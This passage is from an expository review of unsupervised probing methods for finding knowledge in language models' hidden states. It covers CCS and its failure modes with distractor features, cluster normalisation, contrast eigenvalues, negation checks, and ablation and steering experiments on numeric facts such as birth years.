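A perfect probe, as noted earlier, can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question contains the letter k. Real probes never quite reach zero loss, because a sigmoid's output stays strictly between 0 and 1. The other proof covers them. It starts from any trained probe and any list of desired answers, right or wrong. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one, subtract both of its outputs from 1:

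| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | Answer | Consistency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Altered | 0.1 | 0.7 | No | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The answer changes without changing the loss, so for any trained probe and any set of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers with the same loss. The confidence column uses the paper's corrected term, which treats outputs near 1 like outputs near 0.

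The proofs don't show that training would produce such a probe. As with the ranking losses, something other than the loss has to favour the right answer, and the experiments tested whether anything does.

### Banana, Shed and Alice

The researchers used three models: T5 with 11 billion parameters, an instruction-tuned version of it, and Chinchilla with 70 billion. In one task, the model read a film review, and the two versions of each contrast pair ended in "positive" and "negative". They added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the other half. They trained CCS from 50 random starts.

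On Chinchilla, the unsupervised probes predicted the sentiment of the reviews well until the word "Banana" or "Shed" was added to each prompt. Accuracy then fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts with 100% accuracy, and the first principal component did much the same. A supervised probe could still predict sentiment, so the information was still present but no longer the most salient.

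It is odd that this happens at all. Both versions of a pair end in the same extra word, so the word should make no difference to the contrast between them. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain it by supposing that the model also represents combinations of features. Suppose one direction encodes the combination of the answer and the extra word:

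| Prompt ends in | "Positive" state | "Negative" state |
|---|---|---|
| "Banana" | 1 | −1 |
| "Shed" | −1 | 1 |

Each column has a mean of zero, so normalisation changes nothing. Within every pair the two states have opposite values, as they would along a direction for sentiment. The loss therefore doesn't distinguish between the two directions, and the probe tends to find the one with more variation.

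Real data is unlikely to contain stray instances of the word "banana", so another experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then said whether she thought the review was positive or negative. The researchers had chosen her view at random. The probes mostly predicted Alice's view instead of the review's sentiment. With the instruction-tuned model, the researchers had to repeat her view several times to get a similarly clear result.

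The paper suggests that the probes may have found a feature that records only whether the final word matches the "positive" or "negative" earlier in the prompt. This is a simpler explanation than the probes having found the model's representation of Alice's belief. Such a feature would be another combination of the kind shown in the table.

In a subtler version, the task was to name a text's topic, and Alice never stated a view on the text being tested. Instead, the prompt contained solved examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, gave the wrong answer whenever the topic was a company. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given. These probes still did well on other topics. They differed from the probes that didn't follow Alice only in their random starting weights.

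These effects vary with the model and the data, as one would expect if salience determines which feature a probe finds. When Laurito and colleagues repeated the anti-capitalist experiment on three other models, the probes stayed accurate. When the text included Alice's opinion, most CCS probes on Mistral-7B scored near chance on sentiment, but only a few tracked her opinion instead.

Burns has suggested that a model has only a few truth-like features, so one could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* argues that there may be many, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. These sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so further consistency rules might not exclude them.

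### A population probe that looks like an area probe

The same could happen with rankings. In an invented example, a CCR probe trained to rank countries by area finds a direction for population instead. The table gives the probe's scores on three lists. The countries are in order of area, and the populations are rounded, in millions.

| Countries, largest area first | Populations | Tau | Tau in the better direction |
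|---|---|---|---|
| India, France, Portugal, Malta | 1,450; 68; 11; 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Russia, Canada, China, United States | 144; 41; 1,410; 340 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| Australia, Saudi Arabia, Japan, Bangladesh | 27; 35; 124; 174 | −1 | 1 |

If the scorer picks the better direction for each list, the probe gets a perfect score on the last list, even though that list's order by population is the exact reverse of its order by area. The probe's average over the three lists is then 7/9, or 0.78, twice the 0.39 expected from guessing. If the scorer uses one direction for all three lists, the best possible average is 1/9. A test for competing features therefore has to fix the direction first.

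A probe could rank countries by fame in the same way. Fame wouldn't have to combine with an answer word, as "Banana" must, because single-item prompts have no opposite versions in which fame could cancel out.

Stoehr and colleagues reply that they can check the rankings on new lists. That check would rule out features like "Banana", which would do no better than chance on those lists, but it wouldn't rule out population if most of the new lists resemble the first row of the table.

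Stoehr and colleagues also want to find a model's knowledge gaps, outdated information and biases before anyone uses it. This requires the probe's mistakes to be the model's mistakes, which may not matter for ordering product reviews. If a probe meant to rank countries by area puts Japan above Australia, the model may be wrong about their areas, or the probe may have ranked them by population, and overall accuracy doesn't show which.

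### Removing distractions with cluster normalisation

Laurito and colleagues try to remove competing features before training the probe. They average the two hidden states of each contrast pair, which should cancel whatever takes opposite values in the two versions, including truth and the answer word, but keep what the versions share, such as the words "Banana" and "Shed". An algorithm then groups similar prompts by these averages, without a preset number of clusters. Within each cluster, the researchers normalise the "positive" and "negative" states separately.

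In the table of combined features, every "positive" state in the "Banana" cluster has the value 1. Subtracting that cluster's mean leaves 0, and the same happens in the other three cells, so the misleading direction disappears. Sentiment remains because each cluster contains both favourable and unfavourable reviews. If all the "Banana" reviews were favourable, subtracting the mean would erase sentiment too.

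The table shows average accuracy on Mistral-7B for the experiments with random words and with Alice's stated opinion.

| Method | Random words | Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| First principal component | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| First principal component with cluster normalisation | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Supervised probe | 0.94 | 0.85 |

In the experiment with random words, cluster normalisation closed 59% of the gap between CCS and the supervised probe, and 70% of the gap for the method that uses the first principal component. In the experiment with Alice's opinion, it helped CCS but hardly changed the principal component method.

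Cluster normalisation did not remove the effect of the prompt's wording. When Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral whether various claims were true, the first principal component had an accuracy of 0.66. Accuracy rose to 0.79 when the prompt also told the model to take each claim literally and beware of common myths. Both figures were the same with cluster normalisation. The supervised probe scored 0.81 with either wording, so the instruction seems to have made truth more salient without making it more decodable.

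The method suits rankings posed as pairwise questions with "Yes" and "No" versions. Single-item prompts provide no pairs to average. Clustering the countries directly could put large ones in one group and small ones in another. Normalising within each group would then remove much of the difference in area.

### Measuring how many features compete

Cluster normalisation removes distractions without showing what they were. The method of Schouten and Bloem keeps them and measures how strongly each one separates the two versions of the pairs. If s⁺ and s⁻ are the positions of a pair's two states along some direction, that direction's contrast is:

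contrast = −2 × sum of (s⁺ × s⁻) over all pairs

A pair adds to the contrast when its two states lie on opposite sides of zero, and reduces it when they lie on the same side. In the earlier CCS example with four normalised country questions, each pair has positions 1 and −1. Each pair therefore adds 2, for a total of 8.

Finding the direction with the greatest contrast is an eigenvalue problem, which standard linear algebra solves exactly. The solution is a full set of perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue equal to its contrast. The method uses no random starting weights, so it gives the same result every time.

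The pairs differ in one main way if the first eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, but several features are competing if several eigenvalues are of similar size. With Llama-2-7b on Amazon product reviews, one eigenvalue clearly stood out, and CCS found an accurate probe from every random start. The eigenvalues were more evenly spread on exactly the datasets where CCS's accuracy depended on the start.

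COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, had two prominent directions. The first predicted correct answers only 53% of the time. Schouten and Bloem looked at its most extreme examples and found that it tracked whether an answer was pleasant. After "The host served dinner to his guests", it separated "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious". After "A man cut in front of me in the long line", it grouped "I confronted him" with "His guests went hungry", although confronting the man is the more sensible answer. The second direction predicted correct answers 70% of the time, compared with 68% for the best of 30 CCS runs.

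An unsupervised probe limited to the strongest direction would have missed this, and its low score would have made it look as if the model knew little about causes. But the eigenvalues only help to count features. Naming the first feature required reading the examples, and recognising the second required labels. A single dominant eigenvalue could also belong to the wrong feature, as it might with "Banana" and "Shed".

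A ranking study could apply this method to pairwise questions, then check the top few directions against area, population and fame. The check would need some known values, though far fewer than training a supervised probe on every list would.

### A check with negated statements

Another check is whether a probe changes its answer when a statement's meaning changes. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) applied this check to pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. In some pairs, the two statements differed only by the word "not". Each statement appeared once with "Yes" and once with "No", which gave four prompts per pair.

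In a ranking version, a probe that accepts "Canada is larger than China" should reject "Canada is not larger than China". One of the paper's two measures, the contradiction index, estimates how far the probe gives both statements the same answer:

index = p(statement, "Yes") × p(negation, "Yes") + p(statement, "No") × p(negation, "No")

Suppose the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85 for the statement and 0.88 for its negation, and gives "No" the remaining probability in each case. The index is 0.85 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.12 = 0.77, which indicates a clear contradiction. If the "Yes" probabilities are 0.92 and 0.14 instead, the index is only 0.20.

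The other measure, polar consistency, compares agreement with a statement to rejection of its opposite. It is close to zero for a perfectly consistent probe, but also for one that always outputs 0.5. The contradiction index distinguishes them because it is 0 for the consistent probe and 0.5 for the constant one.

As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Scores got worse in models whose hidden states had separated harmful from safe statements, but not in models without a robust separation. This suggests that the probes on the first group responded to the meaning of "not" rather than just to an extra word. The researchers also report more stable results for instruction-tuned models and better separation in larger models.

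The check would detect a probe that tracks "Banana", because adding "not" doesn't change the last word of the prompt. But it would miss the population probe, which labels "Canada is larger than China" false and its negation true. Those answers are wrong about area but consistent with each other.

### Removing a direction from the model

Even a probe that tracks the right criterion may read information that the model doesn't use. Maiya and colleagues tested this for their judging probes by removing the probe's direction from the hidden state h:

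new h = h − [(h · w) / (w · w)] × w

The new state scores zero along the probe's weights w and is otherwise unchanged. Applying this edit to the last token of the prompt at every layer prevented later layers from writing the information back along the same direction. The models were then prompted, as before, to judge the chatbot replies in MT-Bench.

Across five models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, F1 changed by −0.01 to 0.03. The results were almost identical for supervised and unsupervised probes. Maiya and colleagues take this as evidence that the models do not use these directions when they judge.

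If removing a probe's direction doesn't change a model's answers, that suggests the model doesn't rely on that direction, but it may still use the information. Suppose a hidden state stores a text's quality q twice, as (q, q). A probe with weights (1, 0) reads q perfectly. Removing its direction leaves (0, q), and a model that relies on the second number will answer as before. A probe with weights (1, 1) is just as accurate, but removing its direction leaves (0, 0), which erases both copies. The same experiment can give opposite results for two equally accurate probes. Maiya and colleagues think it likely that several accurate directions exist and that a probe finds only one.

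The probe reads the model's state after "1" or "2" is already in the text, whereas a prompted model has to choose between them one token earlier. The probe may therefore have found how the model evaluates a given answer, which may not be how it arrives at one.

The removal affected only the last token, which adds to the uncertainty because the model could have judged the replies at earlier positions and passed on the result in some other form. So does the use of F1, which can stay the same while individual verdicts change if as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The share of verdicts that changed would be a more sensitive measure.

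### Changing a birth year

Shifting a model's activations along a direction can be more informative than removing the direction, because the change in the answer should match the size and sign of the shift. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, made such edits for facts such as birth years, populations and elevations.

They first asked a model for each property of 1,000 well-known people or places. Then they used partial least squares, a form of regression, to find a few directions in the hidden states that vary most closely with the number the model gave, whether or not it was correct. In Llama 2 13B, seven directions explained 91% of the variation in birth years, but the best fit for elevation explained only 43%.

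Next they added positive or negative multiples of one direction to the hidden states around the name, in five layers about a third of the way through the model. Without edits, Llama 2 13B correctly gave Karl Popper's birth year as 1902. Edits of one sign changed the answer to 1929, 1932 and finally 1941. Edits of the opposite sign changed it to 1887, 1882, 1619 and then 1815. The model's answer for the population of Zittau, a German town, went from 40,000 down to 12,000 or up to 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the world.

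Heinzerling and Inui measured the effect with the Spearman correlation between the strength of the edit and the number in the answer, for 100 people or places that they had not used to find the direction. A value of 1 means that a stronger edit always gave a larger number.

| Property edited in Llama 2 13B | Correlation with the answer |
|---|---|
| Start of working life | 0.90 |
| Elevation | 0.88 |
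| Birth year | 0.84 |
| Population | 0.65 |
| Longitude | 0.55 |

Elevation was the hardest of the main properties to decode but among the easiest to change. A probe's accuracy on a property is therefore a poor guide to how much that property's direction affects the model's answer.

The edits also changed answers to other questions. Changing a person's birth year also changed the stated year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. That may be reasonable, since the two years can't be far apart. But in Llama 2 7B the average correlation was 0.65 for the targeted property and 0.53 for other properties, which suggests that the directions partly encode "larger number" in general. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the averages were 0.85 and 0.58. The larger model seems to separate the properties better, though two models are too few to show a trend.

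### From stored numbers to comparisons

Heinzerling and Inui left open whether models use these directions to compare two people, a task closer to ranking. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, using instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They asked the models questions such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi, using only people and places for which the model could state the right number.

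Llama's answers depended heavily on the prompt. Across ten wordings, its accuracy on birth years ranged from 50% to 75.6%. For latitude, its accuracy was only 56% even with the best wording.

The researchers again found directions by partial least squares, this time with the true numbers as targets. Five directions explained over 80% of the variation in each property. They then added a multiple of the first direction to the hidden state at the end of the second name. If this made the second person seem to be born later, the model should be more likely to answer "Yes" to "Was A born before B?"

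In Llama, this edit changed more answers than adding a random direction did, clearly for birth and death years and by a smaller margin for latitude. El-Shangiti and colleagues found a similar effect on birth years in Mistral and Qwen, but only for edits in roughly the first half of the layers. In Mistral, the effect peaked around layer 11 and was gone by about layer 16, presumably because the model has already extracted the number from the name by then.

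Their measure counts every changed answer, including any that moved the wrong way. The comparison with a random direction only partly controls for general damage, because hidden states may vary little along a random direction. Editing a prominent but unrelated property would be a harder test. The researchers also note that the result depends on the size of the edit, which they did not fully explore.

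Still, this is much stronger evidence that the model uses the information than decoding alone. It is also more direct than the evidence from Yuchi and colleagues, whose fine-tuning with a probe loss changed the model's weights. Here the weights stay the same, and editing one stored number changes the outcome of a comparison.

### Why birth years do not settle the case for other probes

The success with birth years doesn't show that an unsupervised probe can measure text quality. Both numeric studies fitted a regression to target values, so neither tested whether a probe could find the direction without them. They also edited a stored fact at a person's name, whereas a model judging summaries has to work out a verdict from the prompt, and Maiya and colleagues' probes read that verdict after an answer token. A model could use a birth-year direction to compare two people but have no similar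 direction for coherence, or have one that the unsupervised probe misses.

A closer test would be to train a CCR probe on birth years without labels, edit the hidden states along its direction, and check whether the stated years and the comparisons change as predicted. The same edit along a direction for fame would be a useful control. Models often choose better-known items in comparisons, so a fame edit could also change the answers. An effect on the answers would show that the model uses the direction, but not that the direction represents birth year. Evidence for that would also require the probe to rank people correctly whether or not the older ones are more famous.
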